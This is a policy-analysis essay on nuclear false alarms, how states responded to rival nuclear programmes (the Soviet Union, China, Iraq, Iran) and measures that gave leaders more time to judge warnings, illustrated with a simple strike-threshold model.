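Here T is the time available and m is the average time needed to check an alarm. If checking takes 2 minutes on average, the chance that an alarm stays unresolved is 0.7 per cent with 10 minutes available and about twelve times as high, 8.2 per cent, with 5 minutes. Over ten serious alarms, the chance that at least one stays unresolved is 6.5 per cent with 10 minutes and 57.5 per cent with 5.

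Barrett and colleagues thought the average time for checking was most likely 3.5 minutes, within a range of 1 to 6. The results are much worse under that assumption.

| Average checking time | Time available | One alarm unresolved | At least one of ten unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 8.2% | 57.5% |
| 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.7% | 45% |
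| 3.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 24% | 94% |

The exponential curve is a convenient assumption supported by little data. The alarms that reached a threat assessment conference seem to have taken longer than these averages. The one on 9 November 1979 took six to eight minutes. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) reports that one on 21 June 1978, which NORAD traced to a computer mistake, took seven.

An unresolved alarm need not lead to war, because a leader can still wait. But in the strike-threshold model, the chance of resolving an alarm in time is roughly w, the chance that a government will recognise a real threat before it is too late if it waits. With the invented costs used earlier (C = 30 and L = 100) and checks that take 3.5 minutes on average, cutting the time available from 10 minutes to 5 lowers the strike threshold from 0.88 to 0.64.

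### Whether calm was the safeguard

Hart and Goldwater rejected talk of a near-disaster, writing that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that people had recognised the machine's data as false, and that the bomber crews who started their engines had taken a sensible precaution many steps short of an attack. Brown drew the same lesson from the November alarm, but GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis".

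The senators have the better case about the events themselves, since no American alarm reached the stage that would have brought in the president. But frequent false alarms can also cause a missed warning. The senators reported "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

The officers gave technical reasons for disbelieving the June data, but the warning system also took political conditions into account. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In calm times, a false satellite signal needed support from radar. In a crisis, the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one faulty sensor could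 be enough. NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack already was. Suppose that on any given day there is a one in a thousand chance of a convincing false alarm, and that a real attack would always set off the alarm. If the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, an alarm has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is above the 30 per cent threshold for a government with no hope of later warning.

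The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore rejects the official optimism. He argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension, because more nervous officers might have launched bombers or gone further. RAND analysts also consider the level of US-Russian tension an important underlying factor in mistaken launches.

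The few cases do not clearly support Sagan's argument that a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD, and nobody fired. Petrov dismissed his alarm in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. The 1995 alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the others, reaching President Yeltsin even though relations were good. Those good relations may have helped him to wait. Sagan's argument is still sound as a matter of probability, but these cases are too few to show how much more dangerous an alarm becomes in a crisis.

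In a crisis, one side's response to a false alarm could also alarm the other, a danger that neither side can check from its own data. If American bombers started their engines, Soviet officers could see this as preparation for an attack, and the Soviet response could then seem to confirm the original warning. After the false alarms of June 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether such a chain reaction could happen. One official would not rule it out, and answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

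## What did states do when a rival's nuclear programme was detected late or misjudged?

Governments have both underestimated and overestimated rivals' nuclear programmes by years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of a nuclear programme that had ended twelve years earlier. These cases are the closest historical parallel to misjudging a rival's progress in AI, because the governments were watching for a capability and had months or years to respond.

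### The Soviet bomb, 1949

In mid-1948, CIA analysts judged that the Soviet Union had a remote chance of finishing an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but most probably would not have one until mid-1953. According to the CIA's own history, the forecast last appeared in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded their first bomb.

The analysts had seen signs of faster progress. In a July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, they noted that the Soviets had completed a chemical plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium, a bomb material. They suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets, like the Americans during the war, had built the plant before they had anything to extract. They also had a reason to expect delay. In an earlier text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy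 Project*, they had reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947.

The first firm evidence of the Soviet test was fallout. An American network for detecting atomic tests had started routine work only that spring. On 9 September, the director of the CIA told President Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific, and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis (Burr, 2019). This was 11 days after the test, so effective warning time was negative for anyone who wanted to stop the first Soviet bomb.

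The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread in American military planning after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong national ideal. After the Soviet test, people argued for it more openly. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A month later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

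Neither Truman nor Eisenhower started a preventive war against the Soviet Union. NSC 68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, predicted that by 1954 the Soviets could seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack, but it rejected preventive war. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

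The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), argues that preventive thinking was much more common in these years than historians had assumed. He also finds that American caution varied with how officials saw the military balance. Officials avoided escalation in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought the United States was weak, and took a harder line once rearmament had made it stronger.

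The US response to the first Soviet nuclear test fits the strike-threshold model, in which a high cost of striking (C) holds a government back even if it is certain of the threat. The historian Holloway reports that in May 1949, before the test, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A preventive strike would therefore have started a long war, probably with Soviet armies in Western Europe. Truman built more weapons instead, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

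### China, 1963–64

By 1963 American officials had no doubt that China was trying to build a bomb, but they were unsure when it would succeed and how much that would matter. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American forecasts and plans for an attack.

| Date of forecast | When analysts expected the first Chinese test |
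|---|---|
| December 1960 | most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | early 1963 at best, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | early 1964 at best, or later in 1964 or in 1965 with normal difficulties |
| 26 August 1964 | after the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | within the next six to eight months |

China tested on 16 October 1964, the day after the last of these forecasts. The forecast dates look fairly accurate, but the analysts' reasoning was wrong. They assumed China would use plutonium, as other countries had in their first bombs, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China instead used highly enriched uranium from Lanzhou. American officials thought the Lanzhou plant had room for only 1,800 of the 4,000 processing stages needed for weapons-grade uranium. The plant made its first satisfactory batch in January 1964.

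In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. Analysts still expected no test that year, because they calculated that China was short of plutonium. As analysts had in 1949, they explained away physical evidence that did not fit their theory. Two prominent nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume a plutonium bomb. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would put up such a tower without planning to use it soon.

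President Kennedy had been willing to consider force. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". In April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda to a blockade, sabotage, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic and warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether he would act against China or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

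In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. A successful raid there might have slowed China's programme, because Baotou made a material used in uranium enrichment, but it would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

The case for a strike weakened as officials changed their minds about what a Chinese bomb would mean. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in 1963 that a small Chinese force would not alter the balance of power in Asia and that China would use it cautiously. In April 1964 he examined four kinds of attack. He concluded that the United States might not have found all the targets, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that a successful attack would delay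 the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years.

In the model, Johnson's first argument implies a smaller loss from an unstopped threat (L), and his second implies a larger C. If L falls below C, the strike threshold rises above 1, so even certainty about the threat does not justify a strike. With the invented figures used earlier and no chance of a later warning, cutting L from 100 to 25 and keeping C at 30 raises the threshold from 0.30 to 1.20.

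On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than attack without provocation. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Johnson was weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate, and Burr and Richelson think nobody can determine how much this influenced him.

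China announced on the day of its test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, which was consistent with Robert Johnson's prediction that it would be cautious. Five years later, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about attacking China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that the secret programme was much further along than Western intelligence services had thought. That mistake made many analysts reluctant to trust reassuring evidence ten years later.

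In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint judgement. Most of them concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They thought it could build one in several months to a year if it got bomb material from abroad, but not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case.

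One dispute concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and they were right.

President George W. Bush argued that month against waiting for final proof, because the proof could come as a mushroom cloud. In the model, he was treating w, the chance of recognising a real threat in time after waiting, as close to zero and L as enormous, so that even a modest suspicion would justify acting. But w was rising as he prepared for war, because inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said his inspectors could give credible assurance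 about the nuclear programme within a few months. On 7 March he reported that they had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived it. The invasion began 13 days later.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the country's nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to restart it. The group thought that he hoped to regain such weapons once sanctions ended, and that he kept his rivals uncertain about his weapons partly to deter Iran. American analysts were partly right about his ambitions, but they took those ambitions as evidence of an active programme.

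The 2003 invasion of Iraq does not show the effect of a false nuclear alarm alone, because Bush's government also believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and some officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. It does show how badly leaders can underestimate the harm a war will do. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 4,000 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

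### Iran, 2015–26

In Iran's case, the leaders' intentions were more uncertain than the size of the programme. Analysts usually express the physical side of the programme as breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon once it decided to. Breakout time excludes building the weapon itself, which could take months or more than a year.

Before 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. The agreement it reached that year with the United States and five other powers allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, to no more than 3.67 per cent. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Iran also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium by about 98 per cent, to 300 kilograms. The Obama administration calculated that these limits lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

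Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant that performs 5,000 units a year would need about 350 days. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, the same plant would need about 80 units, or six days. Low-enriched uranium falls between the two. Breakout time therefore depends on the uranium a state already holds as much as on its number of centrifuges.

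President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and to enrich to 60 per cent in 2021. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than one week.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that powers a bomb, as roughly enough for one weapon. About 42 kilograms of Iran's stock contains that much, so the whole stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

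Evidence of Iran's intentions was much weaker. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In March 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had taken new steps towards a weapon and could have one within months. Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony and said he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon.

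| | What was known about material | What was guessed about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | Iran could make enough for one weapon in two or three months | Western governments feared that Iran wanted at least the option of a weapon |
| Early June 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, with a breakout time of under a week | US intelligence saw no decision to build a weapon, while Israel saw steps towards one |
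| November 2026 | Nobody outside Iran had verified the stock since June 2025 | Western officials thought a secret weapons effort more likely than before the strikes |

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran's breakout time had already been a matter of weeks for several years, and neither government had bombed its enrichment plants, so short breakout time alone does not explain the date. A strike had also become less dangerous, because in autumn 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. In the model, cutting C from 30 to 15 with no hope of later warning lowers the strike threshold from 0.30 to 0.15.

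The strikes did heavy damage, but how far they set back the programme is uncertain. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

The June 2025 strikes also ended most inspections in Iran. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting, 17 months later, that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only one Iranian site since the war, the Bushehr power plant, although they should normally check highly enriched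 uranium every month.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. One of Trump's stated aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to Sullivan's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026). By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal, but fighting resumed. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

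By September, as Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes, a new report had raised alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under such threats. It also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*

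The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported in June 2026 that Western officials thought Iran was more likely to pursue a weapon in secret than before the first strikes. This claim rests on unnamed officials' judgement of intent, the kind of evidence that failed in Iraq. The loss of information after the strikes is better documented. Suppose that outside governments had a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real weapons effort in time with inspectors, and a 50 per cent chance without them. With the invented costs used earlier, losing the inspectors would lower the strike threshold from 0.81 to 0.46. A strike that ends inspections can therefore make the attackers readier to strike again on weaker evidence.

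### When states attack nuclear programmes

These four cases are too few and too famous to show what usually happens. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They used statistical models to compare the pairs of states involved with other pairs. Attacks were rare, though Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941 in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Several, such as Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s, came during wars already under way.

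Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a state to consider an attack when it felt highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb. They looked at three sources of threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign policy interests. Their evidence supported the theory. In one model the coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure. This confirms the reported figure, but the result could still depend on the choice of model or on which cases Fuhrmann and Kreps counted as serious consideration of an attack.

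All three factors describe the rival rather than how long the attacker had left to act. American officials saw all three in Mao's China throughout 1963 and 1964, as the expected date of its test approached. Yet they moved away from a strike because they came to believe that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious.

The research is harder to reconcile with the Chinese and Iranian cases, where costs mattered. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks, and concluded that states will accept substantial costs if the threat seems serious enough. In the model, that makes L more important than C. But American planners cited both retaliation and condemnation when they argued against attacking China, and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plants only after Iran's ability to hit back had shrunk.

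One possible explanation is that the data combine actual attacks with plans that leaders dropped. If a leader considers a strike but rejects it because of the likely retaliation, the case still counts as serious consideration. Fear of the rival may then explain why leaders consider a strike, while the harm they expect to suffer has more influence on whether they order it.

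## Which measures gave leaders more time to judge a nuclear warning?

Blair estimates that a president who learns of incoming missiles has about seven minutes to decide what to do, whereas a government worried about a rival's bomb programme usually has months to reconsider. Since the 1950s, officials in Washington and Moscow have tried to give leaders more time. They have built forces that don't have to be launched immediately, improved the evidence of whether an attack is under way, removed missiles with short flight times, announced tests and exercises in advance, and kept a direct line open for questions. Missile submarines probably helped the most, and they required no agreement with an enemy. Most of the treaties that limited the other side's forces or opened them to inspection have since collapsed.

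### Forces that can wait

Bombers were the first nuclear weapons that a commander could launch on a doubtful warning without starting a war. In the mid-1950s a RAND team led by Wohlstetter proposed the procedure that became known as "fail-safe", and the Strategic Air Command adopted it in 1958. The bombers would take off, fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber whose radio failed would return. In the strike-threshold model, this procedure splits one decision into two. Taking off does little harm if the warning is false, so a commander can order it on weak evidence. The president can put off the decision to attack, which would be far more harmful if mistaken, until the evidence improves.

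A drawback of the procedure was that the other side could see the bombers coming. In April 1958 the Soviet government complained at the United Nations that American bombers had flown towards its borders after false radar signals.

By 1961 the Air Force also kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, and several crashed. One broke up over North Carolina that year and dropped two nuclear bombs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that only the failure of two wires to cross had prevented a nuclear explosion. After another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968 and scattered plutonium, the Air Force kept its alert bombers on the runway. President George H.W. Bush took them off alert in 1991, and they would now need up to a day to take off.

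Submarines made waiting much safer. The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. An enemy cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find, so these submarines reduce L, the loss from waiting when the threat is real. With the invented values used earlier and no chance of later warning, cutting L from 100 to 40 raises the strike threshold from 0.30 to 0.75.

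Hardened silos also gave leaders more time at first. From 1962 the United States put Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos, which an attacker could destroy only by landing a warhead close by. In the 1970s Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten the silos, which put pressure on presidents to launch before the warheads arrived. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) dates the American "launch under attack" posture to 1979, when the Pentagon required Minuteman missiles to be able to leave their silos within 30 minutes of a reliable warning.

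### The dispute over launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead lands. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and say they would first consider warnings from several independent sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the practice, argues that nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until a weapon explodes.

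Much of the public argument has been about whether the United States has a launch-on-warning policy. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, thinks both sides are partly right, because Washington and Moscow have each kept the ability to launch on warning without committing to use it. Late in the Cold War, crews could reportedly launch about 90 per cent of the Minuteman force within three minutes of an order. Some of the most hawkish American strategists still opposed relying on launch on warning. Wohlstetter warned that it would make nuclear war by mistake more likely, and Herman Kahn, famous for planning how to fight a nuclear war, called it basically "irresponsible".

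Blair argued that official policy mattered less than what leaders would feel forced to do. Even if the submarines survived an attack, the system for sending them orders might not. Military planners also expected retaliation to hit a long list of targets, which the forces likely to survive could not cover. Both governments would therefore be under heavy pressure to launch early. Blair did not claim that officers would overrule a president who refused.

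Ford, a former American arms-control official, describes the choice as a trade-off between the risk that an enemy attacks deliberately because it expects to destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground and the risk that someone starts a war by accident. Being able to launch quickly lowers the first risk and raises the second. People who fear a deliberate attack and people who fear an accident can therefore agree on the facts about the missiles and still disagree about what to do with them.

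The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to take its silo missiles off alert and remove quick-launch options from its war plans, whether or not Russia does the same. When it made this case, each country had about 900 warheads on missiles ready to fire. About half of the American warheads were on submarines at sea, which the proposal would not affect. The group warns against taking comfort from the absence of an accidental launch so far. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of disaster at about one in 100,000 flights. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

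Advocates of taking missiles off alert have suggested physical steps such as removing guidance units, storing warheads separately and covering silos with several metres of soil. Critics fear that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. If each side needed a day to do so, whichever finished first could attack while the other's missiles were still unusable, so each would have a reason to start early and strike before the other was done. Brown recounts that the Obama administration considered lower alert rates in 2010 but rejected them for this reason, although Obama had promised in his campaign to work with Russia on the change.

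The objection is strong against plans that would take every missile off alert, including those on submarines, but weaker against the Union of Concerned Scientists' version. An attacker who destroyed every American silo would still face several hundred warheads at sea, and Washington would not plan to put the silo missiles back on alert. But a president could decide to do so in a crisis, and Russia would have to allow for that.

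Ford doubts that Bush's 1991 decision is much of a precedent, because most of the missiles he took off alert were about to be scrapped. The bombers he took off alert are a better precedent, since the Air Force kept them in service. But Bush could safely stand them down because hundreds of missiles were still on alert.

Ford proposes leaving alert levels alone and reducing the temptation to launch early by improving missile defences and making command systems harder to destroy. Making command systems harder to destroy is the safer proposal, because better defences against a weakened retaliation would give Russia or China more reason to fear an American first strike. In the model, defences that lower the American L could raise the rival's L, which would lower the rival's threshold.

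### What the study for Congress recommended

In 2018, the House of Representatives wanted a study of the benefits and risks of relying less on launch under attack. The Senate did not accept that wording, and in the final law Congress asked for ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommended keeping the ability to launch quickly. They argued that it complicates an enemy's plans and that a president might need it to stop further attacks, destroy enemy weapons before they are used, or fire American weapons before an attack disables them.

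They mainly recommended preparing senior advisers better, making forces and command systems harder to destroy, and spotting signs of a coming attack earlier. They also suggested a handbook for nuclear crises, clearer displays for the president, and more non-nuclear weapons that could do some of the jobs of nuclear ones. These measures could free some of the time that procedure uses up, though they wouldn't lengthen a missile's flight. Blair allowed six minutes for reaching and briefing the president. If practice cut that to three, the president would have ten minutes to think instead of seven.

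American officials use similar arithmetic to defend quick launch. Guidance quoted in War on the Rocks keeps the option of prompt launch partly to maximise decision time. In Blair's timetable, sending the order and launching the missiles takes ten minutes. If crews could do it in five, the president would have twelve minutes to deliberate. A study that measured only minutes would therefore count quick launch as an improvement, even though it also makes it possible to fire on a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues avoid this problem by treating extra time as a means to better decisions.

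### Deciding now and firing later

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes a third option, which he calls "decide under attack". He argues that a president who is unsure whether an attack is real should not have to decide within minutes and risk either ignoring a real warning or starting a war by mistake.

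Under his plan, the president could order a retaliation to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who was certain of an attack could still launch at once.

Delayed launch would cause a mistaken war only if a false alarm convinced the president, the president ordered a launch, and nobody could then cancel it. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once a century and the president orders a launch in half of those cases. Immediate launch would then cause a mistaken war about once in 200 years. If the chance of losing contact with the forces in the few hours after the order is one in 10,000, delayed launch would cause one about once in two million years.

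These invented figures assume that the failures are independent, but an enemy or terrorist could link them. Falcone and colleagues, who want the United States to adopt Winnefeld's plan, concede that someone might make several warning systems show a false attack and then cut communications. If that raised the chance of losing contact to one in 100, a mistaken war would happen about once in 20,000 years, still a hundred times less often than with immediate launch. Presidents might give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one, but even if they gave it at every convincing alarm, the risk would only double.

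The harder problem is deciding what crews should do if they hear nothing. Bomber crews turn back unless they receive an order to attack, which protects against accidents. Under Winnefeld's plan, submarine crews would eventually fire unless their order was cancelled, so the country could still retaliate if an attack killed the president. Cancellations would therefore have to reach crews as reliably as the original order. The plan would work best for a country whose communications are very hard to destroy, but such a country also has the least need to fire early.

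### Better evidence

American radars built around 1960 could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. According to Ford, satellites added about 15 more minutes in the 1970s and gave officers a second kind of evidence to compare with the radar data. Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the two.

Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack can make false warnings much rarer. Suppose each system produces ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the two will overlap by chance about once in 260 years. But if one alarm in a thousand comes from a fault that affects both systems, such faults will cause a double false alarm about once in 50 years. Shared faults can therefore be a greater danger than coincidence. Falcone and colleagues worry that modern warning systems have a shared weakness,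 because hackers could feed false data into the computers that combine the signals.

Governments used some of the extra warning time to gain the option of launching on warning, which they did not have before long-range warning. The early-warning radars allowed the United States to put land-based missiles on alert in 1962, and the Soviet Union did the same once it had a warning system in the early 1970s. Sagan argues that the American system became more "tightly coupled" as a result, meaning that steps followed each other so quickly that operators had little slack to deal with surprises.

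Russia has often had worse evidence than the United States about whether an attack is under way. The last of its older warning satellites failed around the end of 2014, and it launched the first of a new type only in November 2015. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars. A Russian leader with only one working kind of sensor is less likely to recognise a false alarm in time, which makes Americans less safe too.

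Washington and Moscow once agreed on a remedy much like Schelling's padlock, the idea that a state should pay for its enemy's warning system. In December 1999, Russian officers joined American ones at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case the change of date to 2000 upset the warning computers. They watched the same launch data for several weeks without trouble, which showed that the two militaries could do the work. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where both sides would share warning data. It never opened. The governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and relations then worsened. Brown reports that the Obama administration tried to revive the project with little success.

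### Longer flight times

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Of these, the Pershing II, which the United States had begun to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, alarmed Soviet leaders most. It could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in under ten minutes, compared with about 30 minutes for a missile launched from the United States. American officials said it could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe them. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, including every Pershing II.

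The INF Treaty is the only one of these measures that lengthened the flight time of an attacking missile, but it did not cover submarine missiles, the fastest remaining threat. Fired from nearby waters, they could still arrive almost as quickly as the banned missiles. A false alarm of such an attack reached Yeltsin in 1995, four years after the last Pershing II was eliminated.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by that promise. It had already fired a new missile of this range, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024.

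### Advance notice

For the first few minutes, a missile test looks much like the start of an attack. Since 1971, Washington and Moscow have promised to warn each other about events that could be misread. That year's Accidents Measures Agreement covered accidental or unexplained incidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and unidentified objects on warning systems if they could create a risk of war. It also required notice of tests that would send a missile beyond the country's borders towards the other side. Each government judged for itself what was serious enough to report, and there is little public evidence of how often either made a report.

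Two later agreements made the notices more routine. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, to exchange messages. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch, including the launch area and where the missile should land. In the model, a notice lowers p, the probability that a launch is an attack. An attacker could falsely announce a launch as a test, but the notice would lower p only for that missile.

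Compliance with the 1988 launch notification agreement has been good, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres have also carried more than 25,000 messages under New START. But the 1988 agreement did not cover Norway's research rockets, and the Norwegian launch in 1995 showed that a notice is useless if it does not reach the radar crews. A second agreement in 2000 would have extended the system to space launches, but it depended on a planned joint warning centre in Moscow, and both failed.

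Europe had a similar problem with armies, because a large exercise can hide preparations for an invasion. The Soviet Union had used exercises this way before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request. American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987. Under these rules, a large exercise held without notice became a warning sign. But the rules made an exception for exercises that began without advance notice to the troops themselves, and Russia has used this exception since 2013.

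These rules had their hardest test in February 2022, when Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and called it training. Ukraine demanded an explanation under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, and Russia did not answer. Russia's silence was informative, but Western intelligence services had already seen the danger, and the warning did not prevent the invasion.

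The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. Members flew more than 1,500 missions and shared the pictures, which helped states without spy satellites. The host had about three days' notice, so the flights were better at showing slow build-ups than sudden preparations. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

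### Direct contact

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took up to half a day to send, decode and translate. In 1963 the two governments installed a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline. They chose text because it was easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think. They later added satellite links, fax and email.

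The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Without that message, the Soviets might have seen the flight as the start of American intervention.

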